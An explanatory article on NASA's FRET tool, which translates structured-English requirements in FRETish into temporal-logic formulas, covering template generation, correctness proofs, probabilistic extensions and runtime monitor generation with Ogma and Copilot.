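# FRET, NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool

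## What is FRET, and what does a user write in it?

The Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) is an open-source desktop program for writing and analyzing the requirements of software systems, especially those whose failure could kill people or end a mission. A team at NASA Ames Research Center in California develops it. Users write each requirement in FRETish, a restricted English in which every sentence has one exact meaning, and FRET translates it into temporal logic, a logic for stating what is true at different times. Other programs can use the resulting formulas to check a design before anyone builds it, or to monitor the finished system while it runs.

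A requirement states what a system must do. Some industries base the whole development process on requirements. The aerospace standard DO-178C, for example, mandates a requirements-driven approach (Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues, 2025, *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language*). Engineers mostly write requirements in ordinary English, which is ambiguous.

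FRET's developers often illustrate this with the Lockheed Martin Cyber-Physical Systems challenge, a public set of ten example problems. Under one of its requirements, a sensor reading beyond its limits "shall latch an autopilot pullup" if the pilot has not taken control and the system is supported and free of failures. In *Let's speak FRETish*, Mavridou asks whether this and neighboring requirements call for a response every time the conditions hold or only when they become true, and whether the response must be instant or within some time limit. Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Requirements Formalization*, add that "latch" leaves open when the pull-up must start and how long it must last. Two competent programmers could justifiably build different autopilots from this requirement.

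The same problem arises outside aviation. Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026), in *Plenty to FRET About*, translated 146 English requirements for a robot that helps people dress. The word "timely" became "within 5 ticks" (steps of the system's clock) in one requirement and "within 30 seconds" in another. Settling such points took about ten hours of discussion with an expert on the robot, over ten weeks.

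Logical formulas remove the ambiguity of English, and analysis tools need them, but few engineers can write them. Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues call it unrealistic to expect developers to write requirements directly in logic, and Mendoza and colleagues describe translation by hand as error-prone even for specialists. FRETish is a compromise between English and logic that an engineer can read and that is regular enough for a program to translate into formulas.

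### Traces and temporal logic

A trace is a sequence of time points with the value of every variable at each one. Here is a short trace for an autopilot whose "roll hold" mode holds the aircraft's roll angle. The values at time point 4 repeat forever.

| Time point | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `roll_hold` | false | true | true | true | false |
| `autopilot_engaged` | false | false | true | true | true |

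FRET's main logic is linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds a few temporal operators to "and", "or", "not" and "implies". Each operator that refers to later points in the trace has a counterpart that refers to earlier points.

| Future-time operator | True now if | Past-time counterpart | True now if |
|---|---|---|---|
| next, X p | p holds at the next time point | previous, Y p | p held at the time point before |
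| always, G p | p holds now and at every later time point | historically, H p | p holds now and held at every earlier time point |
| eventually, F p | p holds now or at some later time point | once, O p | p holds now or held at some earlier time point |
| until, p U q | q holds now or later, and p holds at every time point before then | since, p S q | q holds now or held earlier, and p has held at every time point after that |

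At time point 0 of the trace, X `roll_hold` is true because the mode starts at time point 1. F `autopilot_engaged` is also true at 0, while G `autopilot_engaged` is false at 0 and becomes true at 2. Of the past-time formulas at time point 4, Y `roll_hold` is true and H `autopilot_engaged` is false.

Model checking automatically and systematically checks whether a model of a system satisfies a formula. Given a model of the autopilot and the formula G (`roll_hold` → `autopilot_engaged`), a model checker searches the model's possible behaviors for one that violates the formula. The trace above would be such a counterexample, since at time point 1 the mode is on but the autopilot is not engaged. Runtime verification checks the same formula against a real execution. A program called a monitor reads the system's values as it runs and would report the violation at time point 1.

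### The fields of a FRETish sentence

Giannakopoulou, Pressburger and colleagues, in *Formal Requirements Elicitation with FRET*, the 2020 paper that introduced the tool, explain FRETish with this requirement from the Lockheed Martin set:

`in roll_hold mode RollAutopilot shall always satisfy autopilot_engaged & no_other_lateral_mode`

In plain English, while the autopilot is in roll hold mode, it must be engaged and no other mode that steers the aircraft sideways may be active. FRET splits the sentence into six fields, which come in a fixed order.

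| Field | Text in the example | What it settles | Mandatory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| scope | `in roll_hold mode` | the system modes in which the requirement applies | no |
| condition | (left out) | what triggers the required response | no |
| component | `RollAutopilot` | the part of the system that must comply | yes |
| shall | `shall` | that the sentence is a requirement | yes |
| timing | `always` | when the response must hold | no |
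| response | `satisfy autopilot_engaged & no_other_lateral_mode` | what must be true | yes |

The response is always the word `satisfy` followed by an expression that is true or false at a single time point. The expression can contain arithmetic and comparisons. Users specify everything about time in the scope, condition and timing fields, and FRET uses the combination of choices in those three fields (the template key) to select the formula. Version 3.0 added an optional seventh field for probabilities.

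If the user leaves out the timing, FRET uses `eventually`, which can make the requirement weaker than intended. In the trace above, assuming no other lateral mode is ever active, the autopilot requirement fails because the autopilot is not engaged at time point 1. Without the word `always`, the sentence is still correct FRETish, but the trace satisfies it because the autopilot only has to be engaged at some point before roll hold mode ends, and it is engaged at time point 2.

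The **scope** field specifies when a requirement applies. Without a scope, the requirement applies to the entire execution. With `in`, it applies while a given mode is on, and with `not in`, while the mode is off. `before` covers the time until the mode first begins, and `after` covers the time once it has ended for the first time. Three more scopes begin with `only` and work as prohibitions. For example, Mavridou's tutorial *Capturing and Analyzing Requirements with FRET* includes `Only after arming mode shall the system eventually satisfy fired`, which forbids firing until arming mode has ended but does not require the system to fire at all. *Towards A Catalogue of Requirement Patterns for Space Robotic Missions* (2025) reports that scope gave a natural way to express requirements about operating modes, and that the scope and condition fields influenced how the researchers thought about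 the requirements.

**Condition.** The words `upon`, `when`, `where` and `if` mean the same thing in FRETish. They trigger the response when an expression changes from false to true, or at the start of the scope if the expression is already true then. `unless` triggers it when the expression becomes false. Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues later added `whenever`, which triggers the response at every time point where the expression is true.

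This is the "every time, or only when they become true?" question from the pull-up example. FRETish forces the writer to answer it, but the writer can still answer it wrongly. One of the dressing-robot requirements reads `Upon loss_of_user_tracking Robot shall immediately satisfy motion_stopped`. Taken alone, that sentence requires the robot to be still only at the time point when it loses track of the person. The robot could move again one tick later, with tracking still lost. Replacing `Upon` with `whenever` would prevent this. Using `always` can instead make a requirement too strong. Mavridou's tutorial translates an English requirement to maintain altitude whenever altitude hold is selected as `if altitude_hold_selected`, followed by `always satisfy maintain_altitude`. Under FRETish's definitions, the obligation begins when the pilot selects altitude hold and never ends, even if the pilot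 switches altitude hold off.

**Timing.** FRETish has ten timing options. The examples below come from the same tutorial.

| Timing | The response must hold | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `immediately` | at the first time point that counts | `In roll_hold mode RollAutopilot shall immediately satisfy roll_hold_reference = 0.0` |
| `at the next timepoint` | one time point later | `When currentOverload the circuitBreaker shall, at the next timepoint, satisfy shutoff` |
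| `always` | at every time point | `The autopilot shall always satisfy if allGood then state = nominal` |
| `never` | at no time point | `In drivingMode the system shall never satisfy cellPhoneOn & !cellPhoneHandsFree` |
| `eventually` | at some time point | `In landingMode the system shall eventually satisfy LandingGearLowered` |
| `for` N | throughout N time units | `When errorCondition, the system shall, for 4 ticks, satisfy alarmOn` |
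| `within` N | at some point in the next N time units | `In landing mode, the system shall within 2 ticks satisfy is_stable` |
| `after` N | at time unit N + 1, and not earlier | `When input = 1, the integrator shall, after 10 ticks, satisfy output = 10` |
| `until` | up to a stop condition | `In CountdownMode the system shall, until Count = 0, satisfy Count > 0` |
| `before` | at some point before a stop condition | `The system shall, before TakeOff, satisfy CheckListTasksCompleted` |

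Some of these are stricter or looser than they sound. `after 10 ticks` also means that the output must not reach 10 any earlier. `until` is looser than the operator U in the table of operators because it is the "weak" version, which doesn't require the stop condition ever to occur. A countdown that stays at 3 forever therefore satisfies the countdown requirement. The space-robotics catalogue describes the weak version as a clear advantage because it was closer to the intended meaning of the catalogue's communication requirements. Similarly, `before` doesn't require an aircraft to complete its checklist if it never takes off.

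Getting a sentence right can take several attempts, as an example in Mavridou's tutorial shows. The English requirement says that if the roll angle is greater than 30 degrees when roll hold mode engages, the autopilot shall set the roll hold reference to 30 degrees. The first draft puts everything before the comma into the condition, `if abs(roll_angle) > 30 & roll_hold_mode_engagement`, and requires that the reference `always` equal 30, which would fix it at 30 for the rest of the flight. The second draft moves the "if" inside the response, so the reference is no longer fixed permanently, but it still uses the undefined variable `roll_hold_mode_engagement`. The final version replaces that variable with the scope `when in roll_hold_mode` and the timing `immediately`, which together specify the moment of engagement. The response becomes `if abs(roll_angle) > 30 then roll_hold_reference = 30`.

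Even this version contains a decision that was not in the English. The function `abs` ignores the sign of the angle, so an aircraft rolled 40 degrees in the negative direction also gets a reference of plus 30. The engineers may or may not have wanted that. The sentence is unambiguous, but only somebody who knows the aircraft can tell whether it is right.

### What the user gets back

The user types into an editor that colors each field as it recognizes it. A comments box beside the requirement keeps the original English, and a help panel gives examples for each field. For requirements that follow a recurring pattern, such as "change from state A to state B when C", users can start from a template and fill in the blanks. Giannakopoulou and colleagues saw early on that templates could be useful. Mission developers at Ames at first needed help with the finer points of FRETish, but their requirements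 repeated a few patterns and they learned it quickly. FRET can also arrange requirements in a hierarchy of parents and children, though Chakraborty and colleagues note that this is only for organization and creates no logical link between the requirements.

For each finished sentence, FRET produces an explanation in English, a diagram, and formulas in future-time and past-time logic. In the diagram for the roll hold requirement, a gray box marks the period when the mode is on, and a green band across the whole box shows that the response must hold throughout. In past-time logic, the requirement simplifies to H (`roll_hold` → (`autopilot_engaged` & `no_other_lateral_mode`)), which means that at every time point so far, if the mode was on, both parts of the response were true.

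FRET also has an interactive simulator that draws each variable as a signal over time, like a timing diagram in digital electronics. The user switches values on and off at chosen time points and immediately sees whether the requirement still holds. FRET turns the drawn trace into a small finite-state machine, and the model checker NuSMV checks that machine against the formula. A user who had left `always` out of the roll hold requirement could find the mistake by drawing the trace from earlier in this section and seeing that it satisfies the requirement, but they would have to think of drawing that trace. Mendoza and colleagues note that simulating one formula does not directly distinguish it from other readings of the same English sentence.

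FRET can then export the formulas to CoCoSim, a tool that checks models built in the engineering software Simulink. The NASA tools Ogma and Copilot turn the formulas into monitors. FRET itself checks realizability, meaning whether some system could meet all the requirements no matter which permitted inputs it receives.

### Origins and current release

Dimitra Giannakopoulou and Thomas Pressburger of NASA Ames wrote the 2020 tool paper with Anastasia Mavridou, Julian Rhein, Johann Schumann and Nija Shi, who worked at Ames for the company KBR. David Bushnell and Tanja de Jong had worked on early prototypes, and NASA's System-Wide Safety project funded the work. Until then, only teams at Ames and their outside collaborators had used FRET. The software index Ecosyste.ms dates the public repository to November 26, 2019, and the tool paper, which described the first release, followed at a workshop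 in Pisa in March 2020. A second paper that year, by Giannakopoulou, Pressburger, Mavridou and Schumann, described how to generate the formulas.

FRETish borrows from two predecessors. Matthew Dwyer, George Avrunin and James Corbett published the first, the Specification Pattern System, in 1999. They observed that formal specifications in very different fields repeat the same patterns, so users can pick a pattern and fill it in. The second, the Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax (EARS), offers five informal English sentence templates. *Just Formal Enough* (Lúcio, Rahman and colleagues, 2017) reports that Rolls-Royce and many other organizations use EARS. FRETish reads somewhat like EARS, but each sentence corresponds to a logical formula, as in the Specification Pattern System. FRET differs from the pattern tools mainly in that users type sentences instead of choosing patterns from a menu.

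The current release is version 3.0. NASA distributes it under the Apache License 2.0, a permissive open-source license, and the *FRET* repository lists Andreas Katis and Mavridou as contacts. A public copy of the repository from April 8, 2025 already had that version number. In *Announcing NASA’s Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) v3.0!*, Mavridou names the probability field and the automatic generation of test cases from requirements as the main additions. She credits the release to the rest of the team, Katis, Schumann, Pressburger and Khanh Trinh, and to a summer intern, Gricel Vázquez. Giannakopoulou and Shi have left the team. The project now accepts code from outside contributors who sign a license agreement.

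## How does a FRETish sentence become a formula, and can the formula be trusted?

The template key of a FRETish sentence determines the shape of its formula, and the rest of the sentence supplies only the names and numbers that FRET puts into it. Classic FRETish, the language before its recent additions, has eight scope options (including no scope), two condition options (present or absent) and ten timing options, which makes 8 × 2 × 10 = 160 template keys. The roll hold requirement has the key [in, null, always], where "null" means the writer left the field out.

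The dressing-robot requirement about lost tracking is a shorter example: `upon loss_of_user_tracking Robot shall immediately satisfy motion_stopped`. Its key is [null, regular, immediately]. A "regular" condition in FRET begins with `upon` or one of its synonyms. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2025) notes that recent releases call this kind "trigger" and the `whenever` kind "continual".

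FRET's developers generate the formulas in advance. Giannakopoulou and colleagues explain that the tool stores a set of formulas, an English explanation and a diagram for each key, all with placeholders. When a user types a sentence, FRET identifies its key, fetches all three and fills in the user's variables, usually within milliseconds. The finite list of templates matters more than the speed, because the developers can check every template before anyone uses it.

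### Building the formula

Writing 160 formulas by hand would likely lead to mistakes, so an algorithm builds each one from smaller pieces. Mavridou and colleagues describe how it builds future-time formulas, starting with the timing, then the condition and finally the scope. Let c stand for `loss_of_user_tracking` and r for `motion_stopped`.

The timing `immediately` contributes just r. (`eventually` would contribute F r, and `always` would contribute G r.) The condition then has to tie r to the moment when c becomes true. Future-time operators cannot refer to the previous time point, so the formula has to catch the change one point early, when c is false now and true next. The response is then due at the next point as well, which gives G((not c & X c) → X r). This misses a robot that has already lost track of the person at time point 0, since no earlier point exists from which to catch the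 change. The algorithm therefore adds c → r, which applies only at time point 0. The sentence has no scope, so the last step changes nothing, and the finished formula is

G((not c & X c) → X r) & (c → r)

Chakraborty and colleagues print the same formula in their study of the robot. They caution that `immediately` means "at the same time point" in the logic. A real robot takes time to stop, and the formula does not show that it will stop fast enough.

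The past-time version is easier to derive because it can look back. Conrad, Titolo and colleagues (2022), in *A Compositional Proof Framework for FRETish Requirements*, define a trigger as a point where c is true and either c was false at the previous point or there is no previous point. The second case needs a way to recognize the first time point. "Y true" does this, because it is false at time point 0 and true everywhere else. The requirement becomes

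H(((c & Y not c) | (c & not Y true)) → r)

Both alternatives inside the brackets describe a point where c is true and was not true one point earlier. Since Y c is always false at time point 0, "c & not Y c" covers them both, and the formula shrinks to

H((c & not Y c) → r)

The future-time and past-time formulas impose the same obligations. Both require r at time point 0 if c is true then, and at any later point t if c is true at t but was false at t − 1. However, the future-time formula is evaluated at the first point of the trace and the past-time formula at the last.

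If `whenever` replaces `upon`, the formula is G(c → r), or H(c → r) in past-time logic. A trace of four points shows how the two words differ.

| Time point | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c (tracking lost) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| r (motion stopped) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Does `upon` require r? | no | yes | no | no |
| Does `whenever` require r? | no | yes | yes | no |

The trace satisfies the `upon` requirement, because c becomes true only at time point 1 and r is true there. It violates the `whenever` requirement at time point 2, where the robot is moving again and still cannot track the person.

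A scope adds more machinery. Slides from NASA use the requirement `In cruising mode, the autopilot shall always satisfy if altitude_hold then maintain_altitude`. Let m stand for the mode and p for the response. A past-time formula can recognize the end of the mode only one point late, when m is false but was true before. At that point it requires p at every point back to the start of the mode:

H((not m & Y m) → Y(p S (p & start)))

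Here "start" marks a point where the mode begins. This formula covers every stretch of cruising that has ended, and the general formula in Conrad and colleagues adds a clause for a stretch still under way when the trace stops. Simplification leaves only H(m → p), which is the form FRET shows the user.

Other templates stay complicated. Under one requirement in Conrad and colleagues, an aircraft in flight mode must raise a warning within 3 seconds of an intruder coming too close. With one time point per second, the central part of its past-time formula checks whether the intruder came too close three points ago with no warning then. If so, there must have been a warning since, or flight mode must have started afresh. The definitions also settle a case that the English leaves open, and an engineer could easily write the requirement without knowing how. If flight mode ends two seconds after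 the intruder comes too close, the aircraft has not violated the requirement even if it raised no warning, because FRETish ignores a `within` deadline that falls after the end of the scope.

### Testing and proof

An error in a template would affect every requirement that uses it, so the FRET team built a test framework, which Giannakopoulou and colleagues describe as four modules. A generator produces traces, and an oracle determines whether each trace should satisfy a given template. An evaluator runs the formula on the trace and compares the result with the oracle's. An equivalence checker compares the past-time and future-time formulas for the same key.

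The oracle is useful because it doesn't use the formula. It lists the intervals in which each expression is true and applies the definitions of FRETish to them. In the trace above, c is true from 1 to 2 and r is true only at 1. `upon` triggers at the start of each interval of c, here 1, and `immediately` requires that point to lie in an interval of r. It does, so the expected answer is "satisfied". A model checker must then get the same answer from the formula.

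The team's fullest account of this framework is a 2021 journal paper, *Automated Formalization of Structured Natural Language Requirements*. According to Conrad and colleagues, the framework generates many traces using several strategies, to cover as many unusual cases as possible, and tries every combination of template options on each trace. It caught subtle errors during development. However, it checks past-time against future-time formulas only on finite traces of a chosen length. The same group also wrote both the translation and the oracle, so the framework could miss a misunderstanding common to both.

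Conrad and colleagues proved the past-time translation correct. They wrote the definitions of FRETish in the Prototype Verification System (PVS), a program for stating theorems and checking their proofs. The main theorem is that a finite trace of any length satisfies a FRETish requirement exactly when the generated past-time formula is true at the last point of the trace. It holds for all the classic keys. Like the algorithm, the proof works field by field, so a new timing option needs one new lemma rather than a new proof for each combination. To check that the PVS definitions matched FRET's, the researchers also compared them with the oracle on 10,000 generated cases.

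The proof exposed two mistakes in the 2021 paper's description of the algorithm. One definition left out the case where a mode is already on at the first time point. Another gave the wrong result for some `eventually` requirements whose scope never begins. FRET's code was right in both cases. The work also uncovered ambiguities in FRET's diagrams, which the team then fixed.

The proof is strong evidence that the past-time formulas are correct. It is weaker evidence for the future-time ones, because in 2022 Conrad and colleagues still listed a proof for them as future work, along with an extension to infinite traces. The proof was also completed before `whenever` was added to FRETish. It covers the algorithm as written in PVS, but FRET itself is mostly JavaScript, so the tests are still necessary.

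### Adding probabilities

Some requirements need a probability. No camera-based detector can catch every obstacle on a runway, so a realistic requirement has to state how often the detector must succeed. In a paper dated December 2025 and published in *Information and Software Technology* in 2026, Mavridou and colleagues extended FRETish to express such requirements.

An LTL formula is true or false of a single trace, whereas a probability concerns all the futures that could follow from a given state. The extension therefore uses Probabilistic Computation Tree Logic Star (PCTL*). Its operator P≥0.9[φ] is true in a state if the futures starting there satisfy φ with a total probability of at least 0.9, where φ can be any LTL formula. One of the paper's requirements comes from the aerospace company RTX:

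`whenever q_k RunwayIntrusionDetector shall with probability > 0.9999 within 10 ticks satisfy incursionDetected`

The variable `q_k` is true when something is on the runway that should not be there. FRET's translation is

P≥1[G(q_k → P>0.9999[F≤10 incursionDetected])]

In words, it is certain that at every time point with an incursion, the chance of detecting it within 10 ticks is more than 99.99 percent.

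The probability comes directly before the timing. If it came at the start of the sentence, it would apply to the whole requirement, including the condition. Suppose an incursion happens in one take-off out of 200 and the detector misses every one. The statement "if there is an incursion, the detector reports it" is still true of 99.5 percent of take-offs, because those take-offs have no incursion, so a useless detector would pass a 99 percent requirement. Putting the probability just before the response wouldn't work either, because the response is an expression about a single time point. It is either true or false in any given state, so its probability is either 1 or 0.

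That second problem can still arise with the timing `immediately`, which adds nothing to the response. Chakraborty and colleagues translated a requirement to detect possible collisions "with a high level of accuracy" as `with probability ≥ 0.9 immediately satisfy collision_detected`. The resulting formula contains P≥0.9[`collision_detected`], which by the definition of P is true exactly when `collision_detected` is true. The 0.9 therefore has no effect, and the robot must detect every potential collision immediately. The 0.9 would have an effect with a timing such as `at the next timepoint`.

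Mavridou and colleagues report that the new field and `whenever` together raise the number of template keys from 160 to 560. The options in their published algorithm give only 480 combinations (eight scopes, three kinds of condition, ten timings, and a probability that is present or absent). Even without probabilities, `whenever` lets users require something to happen infinitely often, which classic FRETish could not express.

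The paper proves that the algorithm always finishes and produces a well-formed PCTL* formula, meaning one that obeys the grammar of the logic. This is a more modest result than the one Conrad and colleagues proved. A well-formed formula can still have the wrong meaning, and the team relied on testing to check for that.

The tests use small random models instead of single traces. Each model is a discrete-time Markov chain, a set of states with a probability for each step from one to another. An oracle lists every path through the model, discards those that violate the requirement, ignoring its probability condition, and calculates the probabilities of the relevant parts of the rest. PRISM, a model checker for probabilistic systems, evaluates the formula on the same model, and the framework compares the results. The team generated more than 7,000 models, covering all the keys, and had to analyze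 more than 220 test results to track down problems. As published, the oracle compares the required probability with each path separately, while P adds up the probabilities of all the futures that satisfy the response. The two can disagree when several futures satisfy the response, and it is unclear how the method handles this because the paper does not discuss it.

The tests caught an error that the proof could not have caught. The algorithm uses an intermediate language called SALT, in which a writer has to specify what happens if the end of an interval never arrives. The team had written "optional", which imposes the requirement only if the end arrives. The right word was "weak", which imposes it either way. With "optional", an aircraft that entered a mode and never left it could have violated every requirement with that mode as its scope and still satisfied the formulas. The faulty formulas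 were well-formed and looked so much like the correct ones that a reader could easily have missed the difference.

### What FRETish can and cannot express

To find out how much the extended language covers, Mavridou and colleagues tried to write 391 existing requirements in it and succeeded with 334, or 85 percent. The failures fall into three groups.

| Source of the requirements | Total | Expressed | Failed: limits of classic FRETish | Failed: nested probabilities | Failed: inverted probabilities |
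|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grunske's 2008 survey of transport and defense | 133 | 108 | 22 | 2 | 1 |
| Papers that cite the survey | 199 | 175 | 19 | 2 | 3 |
| A public set of verification benchmarks | 38 | 30 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| RTX | 21 | 21 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 391 | 334 | 49 | 4 | 4 |

Limits carried over from classic FRETish account for 49 of the 57 failures in the new version. The paper's summary gives 44, but its itemized counts add up to 49. The summary seems to have left out five requirements with unsupported time intervals, which would explain the difference.

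FRETish lacks those intervals. A user can require something to happen within 2 seconds but not between 0.5 and 2 seconds from now, as one requirement about a queueing network does. FRETish also lacks a "bounded until", which would require one thing to stay true until another happens and set a deadline for the second. Users also cannot nest temporal operators freely. The remaining failures involve a probability inside another probability, or a statement of certainty inside a weaker probability.

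The researchers calculated the 85 percent after excluding requirements that PCTL* cannot express, such as those about long-run averages. The corpus also used little of the language. Its 334 requirements needed only 43 template keys, and five keys, none with a scope, covered 70 percent of the requirements. RTX used scopes in a third of its requirements, and its engineers were surprised that scopes were rare elsewhere, since modes are common in control software.

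The RTX case is the closest in the study to ordinary industrial use. It concerns a perception system for autonomous taxiing, take-off and landing that combines conventional sensors with machine-learned ones. All 21 requirements were written in FRETish, two of them without probabilities, and RTX checked the formulas against its own PRISM model. Agreeing on what the requirements meant took about 30 hours of discussion over several months, even though RTX already knew formal logic. Some small errors remained. For example, the English text of one published requirement specifies a probability greater than "0.99%", while the FRETish specifies more than 0.9999. RTX was positive about the tool and called the learning period short, but warned that conditions and modes require "a deeper grasp of the semantics" than a novice has. One of the paper's authors works at RTX, so the company's assessment is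 not independent.

Farrell and colleagues found other gaps while using FRET on four projects. They most missed quantifiers, the "for every" and "there is some" of logic. Without them, an engineer cannot write one FRETish sentence about every sensor on an engine. For an aircraft engine controller, the researchers used one variable to stand for all the sensors, by convention. For an inspection rover, they put auxiliary variables into 7 of the 28 requirements and added the quantifiers by hand after exporting the requirements. In both cases, part of the meaning was in a convention or a later edit, not in the formula that FRET generated and its developers had tested.

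FRETish can express a change of mode, but only awkwardly. The natural way to restrict a requirement to one mode is `in modeX`, but there is no built-in counterpart for requiring the system to switch to another mode. Users can track the mode in a variable and write `if sys_mode = modeX System shall eventually satisfy sys_mode = modeY`, but they then lose the more readable `in`. Farrell and colleagues suggest that FRET should supply such a variable itself. Chakraborty and colleagues had a similar problem with vocabulary. Their expert considered a value "correct" only if it was also "valid" and "accurate", but FRET treats these as three unrelated variables and offers no way to define one in terms of the others.

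## How do FRET requirements become monitors on aircraft and robots?

A monitor checks a run while it is still in progress, using only the values recorded so far. It often cannot decide a formula such as F r ("eventually r"), because r may still happen later. A past-time formula refers only to what has already happened, so it has a definite value at every step. This is why the translation from FRET to Copilot uses past-time formulas.

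On a flight computer, a monitor shares a processor and memory with other software, so its memory use must not grow during the flight, and each step must take a predictable amount of time. Past-time operators suit this well because a program can update most of them from their own previous value. H p is true now if p is true now and H p was true one step ago, so a single stored bit is enough for a flight of any length. Similarly, p S q is true now if q is true now, or if p is true now and p S q was true one step ago. Operators with time bounds need more memory, but the amount is fixed. For example, a monitor must store ten old values to check whether something happened exactly ten steps ago.

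### One requirement, from English to C

*Runtime Verification with Ogma* (Perez, 2023), a talk at the University of California, Santa Cruz, uses a requirement meant to prevent stalls, in which an aircraft suddenly loses lift. Under this requirement, if the airspeed drops below 100 m/s during flight, the autopilot shall raise it above 100 m/s in less than 10 seconds. *Automated Translation of Natural Language Requirements to Runtime Monitors* (Perez, Mavridou and colleagues, 2022) takes nearly the same requirement all the way from natural language to a runtime monitor. Its FRETish sentence has, in order, the scope `in flight mode`, the condition `if airspeed < 100`, the component `the aircraft`, the word `shall`, the timing `within 10 seconds` and the response `satisfy (airspeed >= 100)`.

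This is slightly more lenient than the wording in the talk, because it also accepts a speed of exactly 100 m/s and a recovery after exactly 10 seconds.

The past-time formula that FRET generates is long, but most of it repeats one part. Let c stand for `airspeed < 100`, r for `airspeed >= 100` and s for "this is the first time point of flight mode". The repeated part is

O[=10](c & (Y not c | s) & not r) → O[<10](r | s)

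O[=10] means "exactly ten time points ago", and O[<10] means "at some point from nine time points ago until now". So if ten points ago the speed dropped below 100, or flight mode began with the speed already below 100, then since that point the speed must have reached 100 or flight mode must have started again. The rest of the formula requires this to hold throughout every stretch of flight, including one still under way.

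The trace below has one time point per second, and the aircraft is in flight mode throughout.

| Time point | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 to 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airspeed (m/s) | 120 | 105 | 95 | 90 | 92 | 101 | 110 |
| Had the speed just dropped below 100 ten points ago? | no | no | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Does the monitor report a violation? | no | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes |

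The speed drops at time point 2, and the monitor first reports a violation at 12. No correct monitor could report it earlier, because at time point 11 the aircraft could still reach 100 m/s in time. The monitor still reports the violation at 13 and 14, although the speed has recovered, because the formula covers the whole flight so far.

Before FRET can export the formula, the user has to connect its variables to the real system. In FRET's analysis portal, the user marks each variable as an input, an output or internal, and gives its data type. An internal variable stands for an expression, as `flight` does here for `altitude > 0.0`. FRET then writes a component specification, a file with the data about one component's variables and all its requirements, both as past-time formulas and in Lustre, a programming language for control systems.

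Ogma, a command-line tool, reads this file and replaces each piece of the formula with its counterpart in Copilot. The operator H, for example, becomes `alwaysBeen`. In shortened form, the main lines of the resulting program are:

```
airspeed = extern "airspeed" Nothing
propAvoidStall = PTLTL.alwaysBeen (...)
spec = trigger "handlerpropAvoidStall" (not propAvoidStall) []
```

A Copilot program consists of streams, which are sequences with one value per time step. The first line defines a stream that takes its values from a variable in the surrounding C program. The second defines a stream of true and false values, one for each evaluation of the formula. The third makes Copilot call a C function, the handler, whenever the formula is false.

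The Copilot compiler turns this program into C code. The surrounding application copies the latest sensor readings into global variables and calls `step()`, which re-evaluates the formula. If the formula is false, `step()` calls `handlerpropAvoidStall()`, a handler the user has to write. It might log the violation, warn the pilot or start a recovery. The generated code contains no loops or recursion and allocates no extra memory while running. It stores old values in ring buffers, which are fixed-length arrays in which each new value overwrites the oldest.

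The formula stays false after a violation, so `step()` calls the handler again at every later step, and a second loss of speed on the same flight produces no new signal. The 10 in the formula counts time points, so if the application calls `step()` ten times a second and nobody adjusts the number, the autopilot gets one second to recover instead of ten.

### Can the generated code be trusted?

Copilot is an open-source language and compiler that NASA researchers developed with outside collaborators, including the software company Galois. Users write Copilot programs inside Haskell, a general-purpose programming language. Before generating C code, Copilot checks that each stream depends only on a limited number of past values.

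*Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2026) describes CopilotVerifier, a tool that tries to prove that a monitor's C code behaves exactly like its Copilot program. It first checks that the two start in matching states, then that one step from any pair of matching states leads to another matching pair and calls the same handlers with the same arguments. Together, these checks imply that the two programs match for as long as they run. For a small thermostat monitor that averages the last five temperatures, the tool proved 5 statements about the starting state and 44 about the step. Developing CopilotVerifier also exposed several bugs in Copilot, which the team fixed. In one, the C code gave the sign of zero as 1 instead of 0.

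The proof assumes that the C compiler Clang works correctly and that Scott and colleagues' models of what C and Copilot programs mean are accurate. CopilotVerifier checks the C code as Clang compiles it without optimization, so users who optimize the final version also have to trust the optimization. By default, it checks that both programs perform the same arithmetic operations on decimal numbers in the same order, but it doesn't check the results. The proof also assumes that the user's handlers do not interfere with the monitor's memory.

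The earlier proof by Conrad and colleagues covers the translation from FRETish to past-time formulas, and CopilotVerifier covers the translation from Copilot to C. Neither covers the step between them, in which Ogma translates the formulas into Copilot.

Perez and colleagues generated monitors for two of the Lockheed Martin problems and attached them to C code produced from the Simulink models. They used the testing tool QuickCheck to feed the code random inputs. The monitors detected violations that agreed with earlier model-checking results, including some found within seconds where the model checkers had timed out. A serious error in Ogma would probably have produced disagreements, at least for the kinds of formula in those two problems.

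The team develops Copilot under NASA's rules for Class D, the agency's category for research and technology software. The rules cover the development process, so Class D status does not certify any particular monitor. For example, developers must link every code change to a documented issue and supply a script that reproduces a bug before merging the fix. Scott and colleagues report that code generated by Copilot has also supported missions in the more demanding Class C, which includes software for aeronautic vehicles.

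### What Ogma adds

A Copilot monitor still needs code to collect its inputs and pass on its results. Writing that code by hand is repetitive, and a mistake in it could disable a correct monitor. Ogma, which NASA's Langley and Ames centers developed together, can generate this code for three widely used frameworks.

Ogma supports the core Flight System (cFS), NASA's reusable flight software, in which separate applications exchange messages over a shared "software bus". The user gives Ogma a list that matches each variable to the message that carries it. Ogma then generates a complete cFS application that subscribes to those messages, re-evaluates the monitors when data arrives and publishes the results. For the Robot Operating System 2 (ROS 2), a framework for robot software, Ogma generates a package that works similarly. Ogma now also supports F Prime, the framework used on NASA's Mars helicopter.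 Perez had listed that support as ongoing work in January 2023.

The Linux distribution Debian packaged Ogma 1.12.0 on February 26, 2026 (*Accepted haskell-ogma-language-copilot 1.12.0-1 (source) into unstable*, 2026). Newer versions may well have followed, since the closely related Copilot project publishes a release every two months.

### Where the monitors have run

Published trials range from worked examples to test flights, but the test flights did not clearly involve FRET.

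| Project | Where the monitors ran | Kind of evidence | Source of the monitored properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICAROUS, 2020 | nowhere yet | plan with a worked example | FRET |
| Airspeed monitor, 2022 | X-Plane flight simulator | simulation | FRET |
| ROS 2, 2022 | no robot reported | prototype with a worked example | FRET |
| Troupe, 2024 | one rover, moved during a test | hardware demonstration | FRET |
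| NASA Langley drones | drones in flight | flight test | written in Copilot |

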